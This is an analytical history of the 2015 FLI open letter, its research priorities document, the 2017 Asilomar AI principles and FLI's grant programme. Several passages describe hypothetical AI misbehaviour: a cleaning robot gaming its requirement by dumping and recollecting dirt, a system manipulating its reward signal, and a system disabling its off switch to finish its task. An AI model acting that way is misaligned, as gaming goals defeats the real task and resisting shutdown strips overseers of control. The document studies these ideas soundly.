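In a standard version of the theorem, a program that fits all its training examples gets the guarantee once it has seen (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε of them, where |H| is the number of different rules it could have learned, ε is the maximum error rate and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 had 60 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, the network has 2 to the power of 1.92 billion possible settings, and guaranteeing an error rate under 1% takes about 130 billion examples. The Toronto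 team trained it on about 1.2 million photographs. The network worked well in practice, although the theorem gave no guarantee that it would with so few examples.

In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues explained that even a successful proof has limits. Engineers prove a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ is the assumptions and ψ is the requirements. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. The requirement ψ is to pick up as much dirt as possible in an hour, and φ includes the assumption that the robot's sensor can detect dirt on every surface in the house.

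One way the robot can fail is for φ to be false. Suppose the owner buys a dark rug on which the sensor registers nothing. The robot drives across it without cleaning, so it no longer meets ψ. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a house with such a rug.

The robot can also fail when every assumption holds, if ψ is the wrong requirement. In a room with 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once and stops has picked up 100 grams. If it can empty its own container, it can tip the dirt back onto the floor and collect it again nine times, for a total of 1,000 grams. This satisfies ψ far better but leaves the floor no cleaner. Russell and colleagues said the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. But no one can prove that the new requirement is right either, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

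The two failures can also combine. If engineers assumed that collected dirt stays in the container, picking up as much as possible would be a sensible requirement, and it would cause trouble only when that assumption proved false.

This is probably the most persuasive passage in the document for a sceptical AI researcher. It has the same logic as the paperclip maximiser, but it comes from a standard AI textbook and doesn't assume superhuman ability. The example alone doesn't show that catastrophe would follow, because an owner who sees the robot dumping dirt can switch it off and have it reprogrammed. The risk theorists' argument also depends on the claim that a more capable system would stop the owner from doing so, which belongs to the long-term half of the document.

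### What the long-term half adds

Long-term verification is mostly about machines that modify themselves. An AI might be designed to adopt a new version of itself only after proving that the new version reasons correctly. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI can't produce the obvious kind of proof for a successor that reasons the same way. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI had written about this obstacle, and Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome it. The mathematics is sound, but the problem arises for a machine that makes its decisions by formal proof, which neither the Toronto network nor DeepMind's Atari player did.

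"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses, under the heading of validity, how a very capable system could come to have the right goals. It expresses doubt that anyone could write the goals down. Even turning a body of law into a formula that scores outcomes was far beyond the capabilities of the time. If it were possible, the result would still be poor, because lawmakers expect human beings to apply the law flexibly. With reinforcement learning, a sophisticated system might learn to manipulate its reward signal instead of doing the task. The paper therefore recommends research on value learning and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one possible method. It also lists open problems in logic and decision theory, such as how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

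Under this heading, Russell and colleagues also proposed studying how a machine learning system's learned representations of human concepts would generalise, or fail to, in "radically new contexts". For example, a network might learn from photographs what an injured person looks like and then misjudge injuries that the photographs did not include. They said little work existed on the topic and that both theory and experiments might be useful.

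"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested building containers for AI systems whose behaviour nobody could yet trust, as part of long-term security research. Its section on control discussed the risk theorists' central claim, that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. If a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task while it runs and no chance once it is off, disabling the switch improves its prospects. MIRI had coined the word "corrigible" for a system that does not resist being corrected, repurposed or shut down. Russell and colleagues adopted the term and thought both theoretical and practical work on the problem looked tractable. They also proposed experiments on simple systems that seek resources, which is closer to what ML researchers do.

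Russell and colleagues discussed the intelligence explosion last. They introduced it by quoting the AAAI panel at length, including its "overall skepticism", followed by Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study. They used these established AI academics to show that the question was respectable, then added that new research could extend or critique the existing work of groups such as MIRI.

### Whose work the document cites

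In one version of the document, Russell and colleagues numbered their references in order of citation, which shows which half of the document cited each work first. The table sorts the 85 numbered works by the field or institute they came from, with a separate row for other writing on superintelligence and self-improving machines. The short-term column includes works first cited in the introduction. The table leaves out three more works that were cited only by name.

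| Source | Short-term half | Long-term half |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and FHI | 0 | 10 |
| Other writing on superintelligence | 1 | 8 |
| AI, ML and other computer science and engineering | 25 | 11 |
| Economics and business | 11 | 0 |
| Law, ethics and policy | 13 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 35 |

The two halves draw on almost separate literatures. An economist or a software engineer could have written much of the short-term half without having heard of MIRI. In the long-term half, work from MIRI, FHI and other writers on superintelligence makes up 18 of the 35 new references. That figure depends on debatable classifications, since Steve Omohundro, Bill Hibbard and Roman Yampolskiy wrote about the dangers of advanced AI but were also AI researchers or computer scientists. Counting their five works as AI and computer science instead would bring that group to 16 and leave 13 for the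 risk literature.

A simple count also understates how much the long-term half depends on a few people. Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* six times there, more than any other work. They took the argument about self-protection and resources from Omohundro's 2007 talk and Bostrom's 2012 paper. Seven of the ten works from MIRI and FHI are an overview of MIRI's technical agenda and papers on six topics within it: self-modification, decision theory, models of the world, logical uncertainty, value learning and corrigibility. MIRI had written that series with the conference in mind, and all six topics appear in the priorities document. Of the eleven academic AI works, Russell wrote or co-wrote three, including two on inverse reinforcement learning. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass co-wrote another three, on game theory and decision theory.

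Almost nothing in either half is specific to deep networks. Russell and colleagues cited no deep learning papers. The only works they cited on neural networks of any kind were three on verification, from 2006 and 2010, which they covered in half a sentence. Their only source for the passage on how learned concepts generalise, a real difficulty with deep networks, was a workshop paper by Tegmark, a physicist. For reward manipulation, also a failure of learning systems, they cited Bostrom.

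The revised document focused slightly less on machine learning. In the version of 23 January 2015, Russell and colleagues had recommended research on "strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms" and cited work on Bayesian quadrature, a statistical way of estimating integrals. The AI Magazine version omits that recommendation. It also drops seven references, three of them on this sort of numerical method, but keeps all ten works from MIRI and FHI. An editor may only have been saving space, since three works on machine ethics were also cut. Still, if machine learning researchers had spent 2015 pressing for more of their own problems to be included, we would expect some new references to machine learning research, and there are none.

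### Who wrote and reviewed it

Of the three authors, only Russell was an established AI academic. Daniel Dewey had worked at Google and Intel, but by 2015 he was a research fellow at FHI, with "Machine Superintelligence" in his title. Tegmark was president of FLI. János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed "major input" to the first version. Kramár, an FLI researcher, had earlier links to MIRI, and Mallah directed analytics at Cambridge Semantics. None of the five was known for work on deep learning.

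The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) claimed a large share of the credit for the Puerto Rico meeting, listing its role on its website as "Organizer / technical agenda author", in collaboration with FLI. Dewey's authorship supports the claim about the technical agenda, but "Organizer" is harder to reconcile with the scientific organising committee, which had no FHI members.

The list of reviewers looks much more like the wider field. The published version thanks 18 people by name for feedback, 11 of them researchers in AI or computer science: Dietterich, George, Hassabis, Hibbard, Horvitz, Kaelbling, Osborne, David Parkes, Rossi, Selman and Shanahan. Only one of the 18, Luke Muehlhauser, came from MIRI. Some non-technical reviewers also influenced the text. The University of Washington reported that the law professor Ryan Calo had given substantial input, and the section on law includes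 his proposal for a federal robotics commission.

The AI reviewers' influence is harder to trace. The document cites work by five of them (Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan, Hibbard and Osborne) on the long-term future of AI, reasoning with limited computing power, and, in Osborne's case, automation and jobs. It cites nothing by Dietterich, Kaelbling, George or Hassabis. The available evidence suggests that these ML researchers commented on an agenda that others had drafted, though reviewers can change a text in ways that leave no citation, for example by getting a bad paragraph removed.

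### Headlines and objections

News reports made the letter sound much more alarming than it was. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, wrote on CNET that the signatories wanted to stop the field from growing "beyond humanity's control". BBC News titled its report *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the signatories had made no such pledge, and placed the letter next to Stephen Hawking's remark of the previous month that AI could end the human race. FLI does not seem to have objected officially. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed both outlets among FLI's "sample media coverage" without comment.

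Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily attacks this coverage and gives the best early account of what the letter's backers intended. Selman told the magazine that they wanted to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought "a few people" could look into it. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was alarmed that reporters had written about little else. She had hoped the letter would show that AI researchers were responsible.

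Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed CSER, gave a different impression the same week. He listed "a deeper understanding of logic and decision theory" alongside better verification and security, and warned that the challenges would become harder the longer researchers waited. He and Selman were describing research from the same document, which contained support for both emphases.

Days after the letter came out, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. FLI opened applications for the money on 22 January, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

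Several signatories soon told reporters that they were not worried. A reporter asked LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious about superintelligence for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Vicarious was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy and called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Bengio did not think superintelligence was a present danger but left the distant future open. The reporter concluded that these researchers all believed there was plenty of time.

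Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had also signed, made the point about autonomy more bluntly. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he said the popular dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". This objection is serious because a system could be excellent at answering questions without pursuing any goal in the world, and the long-term control problems would then hardly arise. But Russell and colleagues thought people would build agents that "act autonomously and powerfully across many domains" because they wanted them, not because autonomy comes automatically with intelligence. Etzioni's objection doesn't address that prediction. He had also argued, in a 1994 paper with Daniel Weld that the priorities document quotes, that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible way of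 making them safe.

People sympathetic to the risk theorists replied to the critics at length. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, although some leaders of the field had helped to raise the issue. Muehlhauser answered LeCun and others individually, and classified LeCun's objections as "timelines" and "malevolence confusion". By the latter he presumably meant that LeCun was rebutting a claim about hostile machines that the risk theorists did not make. The disagreement about timelines was more substantial, because a researcher who expected advanced AI to be many decades away had good reason to work on something else first.

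LeCun and Bengio may have seen no conflict between their doubts and signing the letter. Commenters in the forum discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* said that both men thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about long-term safety, and a doctoral student in Bengio's group wrote that Bengio had "moved on this issue". This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what LeCun and Bengio told Popular Science.

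In the version printed at the end of 2015, Russell and colleagues included a reply to critics that was not in the January text. They wrote that some people, whom they did not name, had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and responded that "we vigorously contest this characterization". They argued that AI researchers had a duty to make sure that the impact of their work was beneficial.

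That December the technology think tank ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, naming Musk and Hawking. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that managing the effects of powerful technology was "not Luddism, but common sense". In their headline, they defended Musk and Hawking by invoking the standing of AI researchers, although neither man was one.

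### What a signature on the letter shows

The letter provides almost no evidence that AI researchers shared the risk theorists' fears, because Etzioni, Selman and the founders of Vicarious all signed it without regarding superintelligence as a pressing concern. It is much better evidence that, by January 2015, eminent people in machine learning did not mind appearing on a public list with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Six years earlier, the AAAI panel's subgroup on loss of control had wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, both signed the 2015 letter, which had a section on corrigibility attached.

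Hinton, LeCun and Bengio may have influenced the letter without writing any of it. If FLI wanted their names, it needed a text they would sign, which may explain why the letter doesn't mention superintelligence but the attached priorities document discusses it at length. They would then have had a kind of veto over the letter's wording, but no say in which research problems went into the priorities document. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether FLI toned the letter down for them or wrote it mildly from the start.

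## The 23 Asilomar principles, how they were drafted and used

AI researchers could only sign or decline to sign the 2015 open letter. At Asilomar two years later, FLI asked its guests to revise a draft and then vote on each principle. The 23 principles are therefore the best evidence of what ML researchers would support, or at least not block, when they had a formal say.

### From a long list to a vote

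According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. It then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily in response.

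At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list, adding several principles, improving others, and in several cases writing competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees about every version. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of the participants supported it.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who attended and signed, liked the first step best. He told FLI's Ariel Conn that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). If he was right, much of the list came from neither the ML researchers at Asilomar nor the risk theorists. But FLI chose what to take from those proposals and wrote the first draft, and a group that revises a draft over a weekend usually keeps most of the draft's structure.

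*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a lunch session at which attendees argued about what the blogger considered mostly "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes and others got very emotional. A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the blogger's table through the moral reasoning, but the blogger heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

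FLI's account doesn't name any proposal that failed, and it gives no vote totals or earlier drafts, so it is hard to tell what attendees disagreed about. The final text has at most a few traces of compromise. The principle on AI's future capabilities opens with "There being no consensus", which reads like a concession to doubters. None of the 23 principles covers corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, although it was a research topic in the 2015 priorities document. Under the closest one, on human control, people should choose which decisions to delegate, but it doesn't address whether the machine would hand a decision back. Attendees may have voted down a principle on corrigibility, or nobody may have suggested one.

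### What a 90% threshold selects for

If all 158 people in the Asilomar records had voted, a principle would have needed 143 votes, so 16 people could have blocked it. This threshold favours principles worded so that few people object. Suppose 100 people vote under the same rule, of whom 20 think superintelligence is the main danger from AI, 20 think it is a distraction, and 60 have no firm view. Either group of 20 could block a principle it opposed.

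| Proposed wording | Worried (20) | Sceptical (20) | No firm view (60) | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is the most serious risk from AI | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50% |
| Research should focus on today's systems, not on speculation | 0 | 20 | 45 | 65% |
| Efforts against each risk should match its expected impact | 20 | 18 | 57 | 95% |

The first two wordings are definite about priorities, and both fail. The third passes because the two camps can read it in opposite ways. The worried voters believe the expected impact of superintelligence is enormous, while the sceptics believe it is close to nothing.

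This third wording closely matches principle 21, under which planning and mitigation for AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the harm multiplied by its probability. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of only 0.000001%. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that means 75 expected deaths, which would justify a modest budget. If a planner also counts, say, 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the same probability gives 100 million expected deaths. Lin agreed with the principle in general, but worried that such large numbers would "break the formula every time".

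The share of attendees who supported the whole list could be well below 90%, even if each principle had 90% support. If every principle got exactly 90% and people's objections were independent of one another, only about 9% of attendees (0.9^23) would have agreed with everything. Someone who disliked one principle about superintelligence probably disliked others on the subject too, so the true share was presumably higher. Many people still likely signed a list containing something they had voted against.

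The rule gave ML researchers real power, but mostly to block. Any group with more than a tenth of the votes could keep a sentence out if its members voted together, so the risk theorists had the same power. People could also add principles in the small groups, which is closer to setting an agenda, but FLI didn't record who added which.

### What the principles cover and where they came from

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first five principles, on research issues, cover the goal of AI research, its funding, its links to policy-makers, its culture, and avoiding races between developers. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover topics such as safety, explaining failures, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The last five, on longer-term issues, deal with very advanced AI.

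Six of the principles bear most directly on who shaped the list.

| Principle | What it asks | Likeliest origin |
|---|---|---|
| Research culture (4) | Cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers | General ethics of science |
| Race avoidance (5) | Teams cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards | Risk theory, with ordinary product safety |
| Value alignment (10) | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour people can be sure will match human values | Risk theory and academic AI |
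| Capability caution (19) | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI | Risk theory, in the language of scientific modesty |
| Recursive self-improvement (22) | Strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly | Risk theory |
| Common good (23) | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals | Risk theory |

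The research culture principle adds little to science's long tradition of openness. SwissCognitive's *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (2017), a reprint of an FLI article, notes that the principle makes no distinction between cooperating on safety and cooperating on development. That distinction should matter a great deal to anyone who fears advanced AI, because sharing a safety method makes rival laboratories' systems safer, while sharing a way to make AI more capable may bring the danger closer. Lin, more practically, thought there was no AI community that could have a culture, only programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no common training, licence or professional code.

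The argument for the race avoidance principle depends on a large prize for finishing first. Suppose two teams are equally close to building a very powerful system, and each could spend six months testing it. A team that tests while its rival doesn't will lose the prize, so both have reason to skip the tests, even if both would prefer that both tested. The Slate Star Codex blogger heard political scientists and lawyers at Asilomar working on this problem. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, that the problem is also a moral one, because a team that cuts corners raises the risk to everyone for a benefit that goes mostly to itself. The principle assumes that safety standards exist, but Gizmodo pointed out that AI had no formal ones in 2017.

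The two groups are harder to separate on value alignment, because Russell and other academics had been working on the same problem by their own methods. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarised three approaches from the grant recipients' workshop. Russell was pursuing the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning he had described in Puerto Rico. Owain Evans wanted to correct for people's tendency to act inconsistently and against their own interests. Paul Christiano was trying to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. All three were research programmes with methods that ML researchers could recognise and criticise.

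None of these programmes could fully meet the principle, under which people should be able to assure that AI systems stay aligned "throughout their operation". Slate Star Codex describes one idea that impressed the technical attendees. A system could treat reward as imperfect evidence of what people want, instead of pursuing it for its own sake. If a person reached for the off switch, the system could conclude that the person probably understood human values better than it did, and allow itself to be switched off. The technical attendees thought this was possible but would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

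The capability caution principle is the clearest example of a premise about AI risk that sceptics could accept. Dan Weld of the University of Washington told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that as a scientist he opposed all unjustified assumptions, so of course he agreed. But he was bothered by what he saw as an implicit claim that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists with AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the principle because cryptographers plan for the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported it because he didn't want artificial limits on what AI could achieve.

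I think Weld identified a real omission in the principle. It warns only against assuming an upper limit on AI's abilities, but scientific modesty should also rule out strong assumptions that AI will far exceed human ability, or will do so soon. Conn went further and explained the principle as saying that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits, which is a different claim from declining to assume one.

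The Recursive Self-Improvement principle turns Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a rule. At least 90% of the attendees, many of them AI researchers, backed it eight years after the AAAI panel's sceptical report. Their support doesn't necessarily show a big shift in opinion, because the principle is conditional. Someone who thinks no machine will ever rapidly improve itself can still agree that people should keep such a machine under strict control.

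The common good principle has the clearest origin of the six. Bostrom had proposed a principle of the same name for superintelligence in his 2014 book, in almost the same words. The Asilomar version adds that the benefit should not go to "one state or organization". Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle on the list, and thought the hard part would be finding out which ethical values people share.

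By a rough count, about seven of the 23 principles come mainly from risk theory: race avoidance, value alignment and the five longer-term principles. Perhaps two, on verifiable safety and on finding out why a system failed, owe most to engineering practice. The other fourteen could have come from a committee on almost any powerful technology. The principles don't contain the words "machine learning", "training" or "bias". Krakovna's slides list value learning, safe self-modification and anomaly detection (getting a system to notice unfamiliar inputs) as research areas, but only the first two have counterparts among the principles.

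The absence of ML problems from the list is only weak evidence that ML researchers lacked influence, because a list of norms for a whole field is a poor place for technical detail. The inclusion of seven principles from risk theory is better evidence. ML researchers could have blocked these principles but accepted them, in wording mild enough to commit nobody to much.

### Signatures and official uptake

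Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signatures on the principles in early 2017, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. By 2023, almost 1,800 researchers and almost 4,000 others had signed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The researchers' share fell from about 38% to about 31%. FLI's page now shows 5,720 signatures, roughly half as many as the 2015 letter.

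Who signed the principles matters more than how many people did. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis, Bengio, Russell, Musk and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories, and claims endorsements from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their signatures didn't commit their companies to anything.

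California gave the principles their most prominent official endorsement. In August 2018 its legislature passed a resolution by assemblyman Kevin Kiley with no votes against. The resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018), reprints all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Its only instruction is for a clerk to send copies to Kiley. Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, although one of the principles is race avoidance.

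In 2023 another member introduced a nearly identical resolution. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 that August and went to a Senate committee, the last step that Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records. The resolution's sponsor praised the principles for including fairness, although none of the 23 is about fairness between groups of people. The committee's analyst wrote that the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction, although principle 21 names "existential risks". The list was uncontroversial enough that legislators could evidently support it without reading it very closely.

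Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, cite a 2020 comparison of AI principles by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues for the view that the Asilomar list was among the first of its kind and set the agenda for later frameworks. The list was certainly early, but its influence is harder to establish, because FLI built it from existing proposals and later drafters could have used the same sources. Blue and Hogan also cite a review of 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines by Blair Attard-Frost and colleagues, who concluded that business norms of competition and secrecy undermine principles such as fairness and transparency in practice. That finding concerns AI ethics guidelines in general, and it applies directly to the Asilomar principles on research culture and racing.

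### Vagueness, enforcement and the guest list

Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague or inconsistent. Under the first principle, research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". They object that undirected AI could still do good and firmly controlled AI could do harm. They also note that the privacy principle covers data people generate but not data that others collect about them.

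FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre had already defended the principles' vagueness. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", he told Gizmodo about the first principle. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools, not only about making them faster and stronger. That is a fair defence of principles meant to start a conversation, but not of a standard, because if a principle has many legitimate interpretations, a company can nearly always find one that it satisfies.

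The second complaint was about enforcement. Gizmodo observed that developers could violate the principles without consequences, and that nobody had provided for updating them. FLI conceded in 2018 that the principles were not enforceable. Lin argued that norms can work without legal penalties, citing the United States, which did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but largely followed it to avoid condemnation. The comparison is too favorable to the principles, because other governments can tell whether a country has laid landmines, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a company shortened its safety tests.

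The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA produced recommendations on containing modified organisms that became the basis of the US National Institutes of Health's funding guidelines in 1976, so a biologist who ignored them could lose a grant. No funder had similar power over Google or Facebook. Blue and Hogan quote a warning from Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, that this kind of self-government depends on scientists from publicly funded institutions acting early. Once corporate scientists dominate the research, he wrote in 2008, "it will simply be too late".

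The last complaint is about who took part. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI let the public read the results but gave it no chance to shape the agenda, and that the conference left out leading critics of the harm AI was already doing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Emily Bender and Safiya Noble. They mistakenly put the attendance at over 1,000, about six times the real figure, and include Meredith Whittaker among the absent, though Conn's caption to the group photograph names her. The other critics they name are missing from the attendance list, which may help explain why the principles don't mention bias.

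Aguirre said in 2017 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to involve very diverse people but also to ground the process in the knowledge of those who build AI. FLI later opened a public forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, which links to articles on particular principles and invites comments, but the attendees had already settled the text. The Slate Star Codex blogger noticed that most attendees were American or European and had few contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, whose cooperation any agreement to avoid a race would need.

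### The signatories' later record

Within months of the conference, Musk was explaining why the race avoidance principle, which he had signed, would be hard to follow. Conn quotes him as saying in 2017 that companies "kind of have to race" to build AI, because a competitor that races will crush one that doesn't. The principle was supposed to counter this incentive, but it offers companies nothing to offset it.

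The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says on its website that the leading developers are "locked in a furious race" and that competition is already forcing them to cut corners, which is close to the wording of principle 5. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, it had warned governments about the developers in *UK AI Safety Summit*, writing that "we cannot trust them to self-regulate". By July 2026 it was publishing grades for nine companies on their safety practices. FLI campaigns for regulation, so its description of the companies is not neutral. But it also drafted the principles, so the description amounts to an admission that voluntary cooperation has not prevented the race.

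Some signatories later became more outspoken about the danger. In May 2023 Bengio, Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three executives had all been on panels at Asilomar. Principle 21 had mentioned existential risks only in passing and left readers to judge their size. The 2023 statement took a position on that, so a sceptic like Weld would have found it much harder to sign. AI advanced greatly in the six years between the two texts, so the change of tone is not good evidence that the conference persuaded anybody.

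The principle on recursive self-improvement would be hard to apply to AI that helps build its successors. It covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid gains. A company that builds a general coding assistant, and then uses it to write software for the next model, can say it designed a tool for programmers. People choose how to train each new model and when to release it, so no single system is rewriting itself. Yet if each model helps people build the next one sooner, the effect could be much like the one Good described. Even a company that accepted that the principle applied would have to decide for itself what counts as a "strict" measure.

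FLI has changed its position most on superintelligence. The 2017 common good principle allowed people to build it if they did so for everyone's benefit. In 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2017 principle required neither, and a company could meet it by declaring good intentions.

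## Where the grant money went and what the funders made of it

The grant programme that grew out of the Puerto Rico conference paid for research, though neither the open letter nor the Asilomar principles obliged anyone to fund it. FLI published every recipient and amount, and these lists show whose idea of AI safety the funders were willing to back.

### Musk's pledge and the rules of the competition

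Musk promised his $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released the letter, and cited the letter as his reason. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and so would fund the work. He can't have needed much persuading, since CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers and he had spoken in the Puerto Rico session on the intelligence explosion. The signatures probably gave him a good public reason for a gift he already wanted to make. That fits the legitimacy reading, especially as several signatories told reporters that superintelligence didn't worry them.

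A week later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals for about $6 million of the money. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the grants to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", and to work on nearer problems that was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions. It referred applicants to the research priorities document for suitable questions.

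FLI also warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US military's research agency DARPA, or a company's research budget. This policy was sensible for a small donor, which achieves most by paying for work that nobody else will support. But it directed the money away from problems that ML researchers had already persuaded other funders to take seriously.

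FLI planned to award project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000. It also planned larger grants, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, for founding a research centre, but only in AI policy and forecasting, so a machine learning laboratory couldn't win one for technical work.

The rules were otherwise open to newcomers. Applicants chose their own problems and didn't need earlier publications on safety. They sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited some of them to send full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed these in confidence, and a panel ranked them. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 16 reviewers. Their names were confidential, but FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) describes the outside reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. AI academics therefore probably had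 real influence over which proposals won, although FLI had already set the competition's purpose.

### How the 2015 money was divided

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015, chosen from nearly 300 applications that requested $105 million in all. FLI's figures for the total awarded differ. It announced about $7 million, and its annual report gives $7.1 million, close to the sum the two donors had made available. The individual amounts in that report add up to $6,704,830. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. FLI issued multi-year grants one year at a time, so the lowest figure may leave out instalments it never paid.

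The table groups the awards, using the amounts in the annual report. The risk theory row covers the research grants to MIRI, FHI and CSER, except for a small forecasting project at MIRI. It also includes Owain Evans's grant, which went to Oxford, because he was at FHI by 2017.

| Group | Grants | Amount | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI and ML | 23 | $3,554,621 | 53% | Russell on value alignment; Percy Liang on detecting failures; Manuela Veloso on explaining decisions |
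| Risk theory groups | 3 | $1,977,212 | 29% | Bostrom's research centre; Benja Fallenstein of MIRI; Evans |
| Law and policy, with ethics and economics | 4 | $455,210 | 7% | Heather Roff on autonomous weapons; Michael Webb on the economy |
| Training and meetings | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Moshe Vardi's summit on the future of work |
| Forecasting and strategy | 3 | $268,980 | 4% | Seth Baum on paths to superintelligence |

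CSER had said in January that most of Musk's money would go to "direct AI technical research", and FLI kept to that plan. Adding the technical projects of Fallenstein and Evans to the academic row brings the technical share to 60%, up from the 50% or so that FLI had expected in its call for proposals. Policy and forecasting, including Bostrom's centre, got 26% instead of 20%. Law, ethics and economics together got less than half of the 15% that FLI had planned for them, and education got less than half of its own 15%.

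It is less clear that most of the money went to AI researchers outside the risk theorists' circle. Russell, who received the largest project grant at $342,727, and Paul Christiano fall on the risk theorists' side in the looser count of Puerto Rico participants. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to write software for MIRI's problem of self-modifying machines that reason by formal proof. Moving these three to the risk theory row would cut the academic share to 47%.

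Much of the academic money also went to parts of AI other than machine learning, such as proving software correct, ethical reasoning and the design of markets. Judging by their titles and summaries, about five projects dealt mainly with how learning systems fail: those of Liang, Thomas Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Benjamin Rubinstein and Brian Ziebart. Together these projects received $809,581, or 12% of the total.

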